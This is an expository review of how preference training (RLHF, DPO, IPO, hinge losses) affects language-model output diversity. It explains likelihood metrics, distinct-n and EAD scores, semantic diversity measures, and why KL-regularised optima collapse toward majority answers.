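# Output diversity under preference optimisation: completion likelihood, distinct n-grams and generalisation

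## Background: preference training and the likelihood of an answer

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People, or other models acting as judges, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then increases the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. Developers of chat assistants do this late in training, when the model can already write fluent text. It generally improves the answers but also tends to make them more alike, a loss of variety that researchers call diversity collapse.

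Much of the research on that loss relies on the probability a model assigns to a particular answer, which is easy to compute but also easy to misinterpret.

### From tokens to completions

A language model handles text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The text that answers the prompt is a completion, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

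$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the completion $y$, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before the $k$-th. To compute this, one feeds in a finished text by any author and reads off the probability the model gives to each token in it, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.

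The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, which becomes tiny as the text gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has probability one half, the completion has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of that number is −69.3. A completion of 200 such tokens scores −138.6, even though each token is just as probable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both texts the same score, −0.693. Papers usually report completion likelihood as this average per token.

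Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their score when token log-probabilities are summed rather than averaged. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 42% of pairs by the sum and in 54% by the average. However, the sum reflects how the model actually generates text, while it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalised distribution.

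### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Before preference training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. SFT therefore directly increases the completion likelihood of the answers in its dataset.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two further stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. The SFT model first writes pairs of completions and labellers pick the better of each pair, which yields a preferred completion $y_w$ and a dispreferred completion $y_l$. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each completion a score $r$ that accounts for these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater picks $y_w$ depends only on the difference in scores:

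$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the last stage the language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, frozen when preference training begins. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over completions sampled from the trained model. (Averaging over the reference model's completions would give a different number.) The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward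 model is only accurate on text like its training data, and without the penalty the language model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Loss of variety was thus a known risk from the start, and the KL penalty was meant to prevent it.

### Direct alignment algorithms

RLHF is laborious, because it needs a separate reward model and must keep generating text during training. Direct alignment algorithms train on the preference pairs themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and it starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

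$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is hopelessly expensive to compute. But Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model alone:

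$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)]$$

$\Delta$ measures change relative to the reference model, so it is zero at the first step, when the two models are identical. The loss falls as $\Delta$ rises, whichever completion the reference model made more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred completion a log-probability of −120 and the dispreferred one −100, and training moves them to −115 and −105. $\Delta$ has risen to 10 and the loss has fallen, but the model still gives the dispreferred completion a higher probability. This is common. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and found that, when the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that began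 in the wrong order.

The effect of $\beta$ is clearest at the optimum. If a share $a$ of raters prefers $y_w$, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by $(a/(1-a))^{1/\beta}$. If 80% of raters prefer $y_w$, the factor is 4 at $\beta=1$ and about a million at $\beta=0.1$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the trained model move further from the reference model. A value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing whether the log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens, since averaging shrinks $\Delta$. For example, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses $\beta=5$ for a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.

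When raters are unanimous the factor is infinite for every $\beta$. That is less exotic than it sounds, because most datasets record a single verdict per pair, and a single verdict is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this weakness and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with a square:

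$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tau\Delta-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is smallest when $\Delta$ equals $1/(2\tau)$ and grows if training pushes $\Delta$ past that value, so $\tau$ sets the size of the gap that training aims for. If the reference model divides its probability equally between two answers and raters always choose the first, DPO drives the first answer's probability towards 1 regardless of $\beta$. IPO stops at about 62% when $\tau=1$ and at 99% when $\tau=0.1$.

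A third loss, the hinge, comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*:

$$L_{\mathrm{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;\gamma-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Once the preferred completion leads by the margin $\gamma$, this loss is zero and the pair contributes no gradient to it. The loss does not use the reference model. Zhao and colleagues instead kept the model near its starting point by adding a second term that raises the likelihood of a target text, so they did not have to hold a frozen copy of the model in memory.

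Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared the DPO, IPO and hinge losses in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They added a regularising term to the hinge loss, which otherwise omits the reference model. The term, $\log(1+\exp(1-\log[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)]))$, penalises a fall in the preferred completion's likelihood, and its weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly. They used summed token log-probabilities to train with DPO and IPO, and averaged ones for the hinge loss. The likelihoods they reported were averages for all three losses, without the reference model's score subtracted.

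### Holding up the preferred completion

Without such extra terms, all three losses depend only on the difference between two log-probabilities. If the preferred completion's log-probability falls from −100 to −120 while the dispreferred one's falls from −110 to −160, the gap widens from 10 to 40 and the loss improves. Such a fall in the preferred completion's log-probability is common in practice, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

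Many recipes counter it with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the SFT objective applied to the preferred completions:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{NLL}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{NLL}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)]$$

$L_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is any of the losses above, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the extra term. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) divided the term by the length of the response and gave it a weight of 1. On grade-school mathematics problems, one round of training with it brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. According to Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Nemotron were also trained with an NLL term. More recently, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts the loss of Pang and colleagues,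 and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds the term to length-normalised DPO with a weight of 0.5.

### Win rate and win probability

Whether the resulting answers are any good is a separate matter, and the standard measure is the win rate. The model and a competitor answer the same prompts, a judge compares the answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. The competitor may be another model or a set of human-written references; the judge may be a person, a general-purpose language model or a reward model. In symbols, with $\pi_c$ for the competitor,

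$$\text{win rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_c\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y_c\mid x)\big]$$

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that this quantity, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probability, is the only evaluation that respects both what judges prefer and how often the model produces each answer. The proof does not establish that the judge is a good one, and judges can, for instance, favour length. In the summarisation experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the win rate against human references rose from 45% after SFT to 86% with the best hinge variant, while the average summary grew from 24 words to 38. The gain held up in human ratings at comparable lengths. Some benchmarks now include a statistical correction for length, which can raise or lower scores. For one version of length-normalised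 DPO, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the correction raised a Mistral model's score from 18.2% to 22.1% and lowered a Llama model's from 31.8% to 29.4%.

Win probability is a graded relative of the win rate. Shi and colleagues had a reward model score both answers and computed

$$P_{\mathrm{win}}=\sigma(r_v-r_c)$$

where $r_v$ is the reward of the trained model's answer and $r_c$ that of the competitor's. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, now in the service of evaluation. The two measures can diverge. A model that beats its competitor by 0.1 reward points on every prompt has a win rate of 100% if one simply counts the higher score as a win, and an average win probability of only 52.5%.

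### Scoring a fixed answer, sampling a new one

Completion likelihood is the probability a model assigns to a fixed answer from a dataset, while win rate is measured on answers the model generates. Most measures of output diversity also use generated answers, so they depend on sampling settings that do not affect completion likelihood. One such setting is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at a temperature of 1 to measure diversity. Shi and colleagues generated their answers at 0.5, which favours the more likely tokens.

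A change in the likelihood of the preferred completion reveals little about how output diversity has changed. For example, a model might have three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, where A is the preferred completion in the dataset. Training might change these to 0.34, 0.64 and 0.02, or to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. A is equally likely in both cases, but the model has become more repetitive in the first and more varied in the second. We can't tell from these probabilities whether B is a good answer.

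The two kinds of measurement also diverge in real training. Chen and colleagues followed a model through DPO and recorded both its win rate and how often it gave the preferred completion the higher probability. The two rose together while the model was near its starting point. Later, the model kept ranking more of the fixed pairs correctly and its test loss kept falling, but its own answers won less often.

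### The puzzle

Preference training tends to make a model's outputs more uniform. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models gave less varied answers than SFT models, especially when answering the same prompt repeatedly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found large losses of diversity in a recent family of open models after the full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. However, Shi and colleagues found that, among models trained with the same direct alignment algorithm, those that gave the preferred completions a lower likelihood tended to produce more distinct n-grams (different runs of consecutive tokens) across their answers. They argue that this variety helps a model on unfamiliar prompts, up to a point. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because Shi and colleagues compared preference-trained models with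 one another rather than comparing models before and after a stage of training.

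## Counting distinct n-grams, and what the count misses

Shi and colleagues measured the variety in a set of answers by counting distinct n-grams, which takes little compute. A unigram is an n-gram of one token, and a bigram is an n-gram of two.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) used distinct n-gram counts to study chatbots that gave safe, empty replies. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of one model's replies to lines of film dialogue.

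### The distinct-n ratio

The distinct-n score is a simple ratio:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

Suppose a model produces two outputs, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug". Together they contain 12 unigrams, of which 7 are different (the, cat, sat, on, mat, dog, rug), so distinct-1 is 7/12, or 0.58. Each sentence has five bigrams, and both contain "sat on" and "on the", so there are 8 different bigrams out of 10 and distinct-2 is 0.80. Li and colleagues divided both counts by the number of words, which would make the bigram score 8/12, or 0.67. Later papers usually divide by the number of n-grams.

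Li and colleagues divided the distinct count by length so that long sentences would not have an advantage. This overcorrects, because common words recur: every extra word adds to the total, but only new words add to the distinct count. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) note that psychologists had the same problem when they used this ratio to assess children's vocabulary, since children scored lower the more they said. They then tested sets of text, each containing 2,000 sentences of the same length, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial word distribution. The ratio fell steeply as the sentences got longer, even when the underlying distribution of words stayed the same. A model can therefore raise its score by giving shorter answers.

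### Adjusting for the expected count

Liu and colleagues replaced the denominator with the number of distinct tokens that random text of the same length would contain. Imagine drawing C tokens at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely ones. A particular token fails to come up in one draw with probability (V−1)/V, and in all C draws with probability ((V−1)/V)^C. It therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − ((V−1)/V)^C. Adding this up over all V tokens gives the expected number of distinct tokens. If the real text contains N distinct tokens, its expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is

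$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Real words are not equally likely, so the expected count under real language would be a better baseline. Liu and colleagues had no efficient way to compute it and instead assumed that it is roughly proportional to the expected count for equally likely words.

They recommend using the same vocabulary size when comparing methods, such as the 30,522 tokens of BERT, an older language model. Suppose one text has 400 distinct tokens out of 1,000, and another has 10,000 out of 100,000. The raw ratio drops from 0.40 to 0.10. With BERT's vocabulary size, the expected counts of distinct tokens are about 984 and 29,369, so EAD drops only from 0.41 to 0.34.

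The adjustment stops working when C is small compared with V, because random text then hardly ever repeats a token. The expected count is almost equal to C, so EAD almost equals the raw ratio. For 16 summaries of 30 tokens each, the adjustment changes the score by less than 1%. Real text of that size already repeats many common words, so most of the penalty on length remains. Kirk and colleagues, who used EAD, saw no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models and suspected that their metrics suited only short outputs. They also warned that RLHF models' longer answers could confound the comparison.

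Liu and colleagues tested EAD against human judgement using the replies of ten dialogue systems on two datasets, DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles. Crowd workers rated groups of 15 replies, with 100 groups per system and at least three raters per group. The table shows how each automatic score correlates with the ratings across the ten systems. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare rankings.

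| Dataset | Coefficient | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DailyDialog | Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DailyDialog | Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| OpenSubtitles | Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| OpenSubtitles | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| OpenSubtitles | Kendall | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD did better in every row, but with only ten systems, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The instructions also favoured EAD, because they defined lexical diversity as the use of many different words and told raters to bear in mind that new words are harder to add in longer sentences. EAD makes the same adjustment for length. The test therefore supports EAD as a measure of varied wording, but it doesn't show whether EAD tracks varied ideas.

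### Choices that change the score

Researchers who report EAD still have to choose the length of the n-grams. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that averaging the distinct-n scores for n = 1 to 5 worked better than any single n, and Kirk and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues all average over the same range. In the cat and dog sentences, seven of the eight trigrams are distinct, as are all six 4-grams and all four 5-grams, so the average of the five raw ratios is 0.85. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, used 4-grams alone. That measure would rate the two sentences as maximally diverse, even though they share a structure and most of their words.

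The formula is also less suited to longer n-grams. Karouzos and colleagues set V to the size of the model's vocabulary for every n and let C be the number of n-grams, but a vocabulary of V tokens allows V² possible bigrams and V⁵ possible 5-grams. The denominator can never exceed V, while a long text can contain more than V distinct 5-grams, so the score can exceed 1. If a set of answers contains 100,000 5-grams, 90,000 of them distinct, its score with V = 30,522 is 3.1. Liu and colleagues describe values above 1 as extremely rare, which is true for single tokens but not for longer n-grams in large samples.

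Karouzos and colleagues clip EAD to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide real differences. Clipping the 5-gram score alone, for example, would give a set with 40,000 distinct 5-grams out of 100,000 the same score as the set with 90,000. Without clipping, the longest n-grams can dominate the average. Once a sample is much larger than V, the denominator barely grows, so the length bias may reverse, with longer answers that contain more distinct n-grams scoring higher. EAD values from papers that use different vocabularies, sample sizes or clipping rules are therefore not comparable.

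Even without clipping, scores can cluster near the top of the scale. Kirk and colleagues found that their SFT model's EAD was about as high for repeated answers to one prompt as for answers to different prompts, although different prompts should produce more variety. They suggested that the score for a single prompt was already close to the maximum, so the score for different prompts could not be much higher.

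### One prompt or many

An n-gram count needs a set of texts, and there are two natural ways to collect one. Let $O_i$ be a set of K outputs for prompt i, let $O_i[1]$ be the first of them, and let D be any diversity measure. For M prompts, Kirk and colleagues define

$$\text{per-input diversity}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}D(O_i)$$

$$\text{cross-input diversity}=D\big(\{O_1[1],\,O_2[1],\ldots,O_M[1]\}\big)$$

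The study used 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is low when a user asks for another poem and gets much the same one. Cross-input diversity falls when a model uses the same phrases or format whatever the question.

A model that has memorised one answer to each question has almost no per-input diversity, but its cross-input diversity may be high because the questions differ. The cross-input score also depends on the prompts, since a mixture of coding tasks and history questions produces varied vocabulary from almost any model. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if the models answer the same prompts.

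Shi and colleagues reported EAD across inputs, so more distinct n-grams in their experiments means that a model's answers to different prompts had less wording in common. It does not mean that the model would answer the same prompt in more ways.

### Entropy and probability mass over the top k tokens

Measuring per-input diversity directly is expensive: 16 answers to 500 prompts come to 8,000 texts for each model. Shi and colleagues, who tracked their models throughout training, used a cheaper substitute that needs no repeated sampling. At each step of a text, they took the k most likely next tokens and computed the entropy of their probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_k$:

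$$H_k=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all k tokens are equally likely. Shi and colleagues set k to 10 and used base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. A footnote in their paper gives the maximum as 1, which would be right for base-10 logarithms or for entropy divided by its maximum. Switching between these scales multiplies every value by the same factor, so it does not affect whether entropy rises or falls during training, but anyone reusing a threshold needs to know which scale it was set on.

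Top-k probability mass is the sum $p_1+\cdots+p_k$, before any rescaling. It shows how much probability lies outside the top k tokens, which the entropy of the rescaled top tokens does not. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1. Their mass is 1 and their entropy is 3.32 bits. If each instead has a probability of 0.05, and thousands of unlikely tokens share the other half, the mass falls to 0.5 and the model is far more likely to produce one of those unlikely tokens. The entropy is still 3.32 bits if we first rescale the ten probabilities to sum to one. Shi and colleagues later use falls in entropy and in mass as warning signs of declining quality.

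Uncertainty about the next token is an imperfect guide to how much whole answers differ. Suppose a model starts a 100-token answer with "Yes" or "No", each with probability one half, and the first token determines the rest. The average entropy is only 0.01 bits per token, yet half the samples contradict the other half. If the model instead chooses at random between two synonyms at 20 points in an answer of the same length, the average entropy is 20 times as high, but the million or so possible wordings all mean the same thing.

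### Measuring differences in meaning

Several measures try to compare what texts mean. The most common starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sentence-BERT is a widely used family of such networks. If $e_i$ is the embedding of output i, the semantic diversity of K outputs is one minus their average cosine similarity:

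$$D_{\text{embed}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The result is 0 when all the embeddings are the same and approaches 1 when they have little in common.

Natural language inference (NLI) diversity measures logical relations instead. An NLI model estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average the result over both orders of the pair, and subtract the average over all pairs from 1. Outputs that imply one another score near 0, unrelated outputs near 1, and contradictory outputs above 1. Because NLI models are trained on single sentences, long answers have to be handled differently, for example by comparing only their first sentences. A high score is also not always desirable, since a model that gives contradictory answers to a factual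 question must be wrong at least some of the time.

The Vendi score estimates how many truly different outputs a set contains. One puts the cosine similarities of all K outputs into a square table, divides it by K, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

K identical outputs score 1, and K outputs with nothing in common score K. If four outputs are two copies of a cat joke and two of a lawyer joke, and the jokes have a similarity of zero, the score is 2. With three copies of the cat joke and one of the lawyer joke, the score falls to about 1.75 because one joke now dominates.

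### Paraphrase and nonsense

Researchers developed measures of meaning because rewording alone raises n-gram counts. To isolate this problem, Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. Each worker then chose one of their replies and rephrased it five times. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set of paraphrases included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". A good measure of content diversity should separate the two kinds of set. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the kind of set, over 200 sets per task.

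| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Continuations of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human rating | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct n-grams did worst on all three tasks, giving many sets of both kinds scores near the maximum. They did much better when Tevet and Berant varied a model's sampling temperature, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.91, higher than those of human raters. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of the text and not its content. Kirk and colleagues cite this study as evidence that their diversity metrics align well with human judgement. That is fair for embedding distance, but it holds for distinct n-grams only if diversity means variety of form.

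Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can still move in opposite directions in newer models. In the Olmo 3 family, for example, Karouzos and colleagues found tasks on which EAD rose after training while semantic diversity fell.

Measures based on n-grams can also score nonsense as diverse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 diversity measures on sets of four short sentences that had to combine given words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". They made some sets less diverse by adding paraphrases, and spoiled others by shuffling the words or asking a model for illogical sentences. The n-gram measures worked reasonably well on fluent sentences but gave high scores to the nonsense, while measures based on embeddings were reliable on both.

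That study used GPT-4o to rate the diversity of each set. On a sample of 70 pairs of fluent sets, GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse set matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators did not judge nonsense, and Zhang and colleagues had told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. The result therefore follows partly from how they defined diversity, though few readers would want a measure that gives shuffled words a high score.

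Human judgements of modern chatbot answers show a similar pattern. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, 2025) showed people 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses and asked whether a user would find the two meaningfully different. The majority verdict of 11 annotators had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a measure of word overlap and 0.78 with embedding distance. Language-model judges agreed more closely with that verdict, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, when Jain and colleagues told them which differences matter for the type of task. For example, a change of plot or setting matters in a story, but a change of phrasing doesn't matter when a question has one correct answer.

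Both automatic measures did worst on questions with one correct answer, where the correlation was 0.25 for word overlap and 0.43 for embeddings. On creative writing they reached 0.70 and 0.79, both higher than one of the three judge models, which reached 0.67. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so these comparisons within task types are rough.

Human ratings of variety are also flawed, because people mark down variety when the texts are bad. Tevet and Berant noticed this in pilot tests, so they had raters score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a similar pattern among raters of five-story sets. Relative to the other methods, a training method called DDPO fared worse on diversity with human raters than with the automatic measure, and its stories scored only 1.8 out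 of 5 for quality. Poor quality may explain the drop, but three methods are too few to establish that.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used EAD to measure the variety of wording within each of 200 short stories, half by people and half by language models, and compared the scores with human ratings. Stories with higher EAD tended to score slightly lower for surprise, originality and value, although none of these correlations was statistically significant. This is a reason not to treat a high n-gram score as a sign of good writing. Because the study assessed the creativity of individual stories, it did not test whether EAD can detect repetition across a set of answers.

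One response to these problems is to count only outputs that are good enough to use. Shypula and colleagues point out that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. They define effective semantic diversity as the number of valid outputs with different meanings, divided by the number of outputs sampled. This can be measured exactly for computer programs. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input, and two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results. If a model writes ten programs, and six are valid but two of those have the same meaning, its score is 0.5.

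Measuring diversity by embedding distance alone can lead to a very different conclusion. When Shypula and colleagues did this for programs from three Llama 3.1 models, the base model, which had not been fine-tuned, appeared the most diverse, even though very few of its programs were valid.

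## Why preference objectives concentrate a model's outputs

A model can lose output diversity even when training works as intended, because the distribution that maximises the RLHF objective is often narrow. Mistakes in training, such as using an inaccurate reward model, can also cause diversity collapse.

### The distribution that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective can be written as a sum over completions:

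$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator resembles a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution π*, the same solution that DPO starts from, and the objective becomes

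$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Only the last term of J depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. Maximising reward under this penalty is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence to π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes.

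Z cancels when we compare two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base much of their argument on the formula that remains:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the trained model fits those choices perfectly. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) state these conditions for a family of losses that includes DPO in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*. The comparisons must also link all the completions the model could produce, since the loss doesn't directly constrain a completion that never appears in a pair. Real datasets cover only a tiny share of possible texts, so this optimum is an idealisation for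 DPO. IPO and the hinge loss target a fixed margin, and the results below do not directly apply to them.

### From a majority to a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum means when raters disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a share p of raters prefers y to y′. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly satisfies

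$$p=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}$$

so $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to p. Substituting this into π* gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

and the same holds for y′ with 1 − p in place of p. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means that training raises the raters' shares to the 10th or the 100th power. The table shows how often the optimal model would give the majority's answer if the reference model found both answers equally likely.

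| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the 55/45 split at β = 0.1, for example, the odds are (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1.

The effect can be stronger when there are more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. Their result extends to this case if p is the share of people who like an answer best. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the optimal model would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time. Training raises the ratio between the top two answers' shares to the 10th power, and while the leading answer again has 55%, the second now has 20%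 instead of 45%.

A small β has this effect because the formula for π* divides differences in reward by β before exponentiating them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one completion to another, so a β below 1 magnifies those odds. A β above 1 shrinks them and moves the optimum back towards the reference model.

β also has two jobs, because the KL penalty has two parts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes it as

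$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Subtracting a KL penalty with weight β from the objective is equivalent to adding two terms, each with weight β. The first is the entropy H(π), which is larger when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The second is larger when the model favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Lowering β to let the model depart further from the reference model therefore also weakens the incentive to keep answers varied. Slocum and colleagues address this with Soft Preference Learning, which gives each term its own coefficient.

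The table assumes equal reference probabilities, which whole completions rarely have. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a log-probability of −100 and another −120. At β = 0.1, the second answer's reward must be 2 higher for it to become as likely as the first, so 88% of raters must prefer it. GX-Chen and colleagues show how the favoured answer depends on β in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the two become equally likely at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the trained model favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the better, rarer one at β = 0.10.

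### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores a minority's preferences. They argue that a model should give each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply, so that an 80/20 split among raters produces an 80/20 split among outputs. The RLHF optimum generally doesn't match these proportions, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

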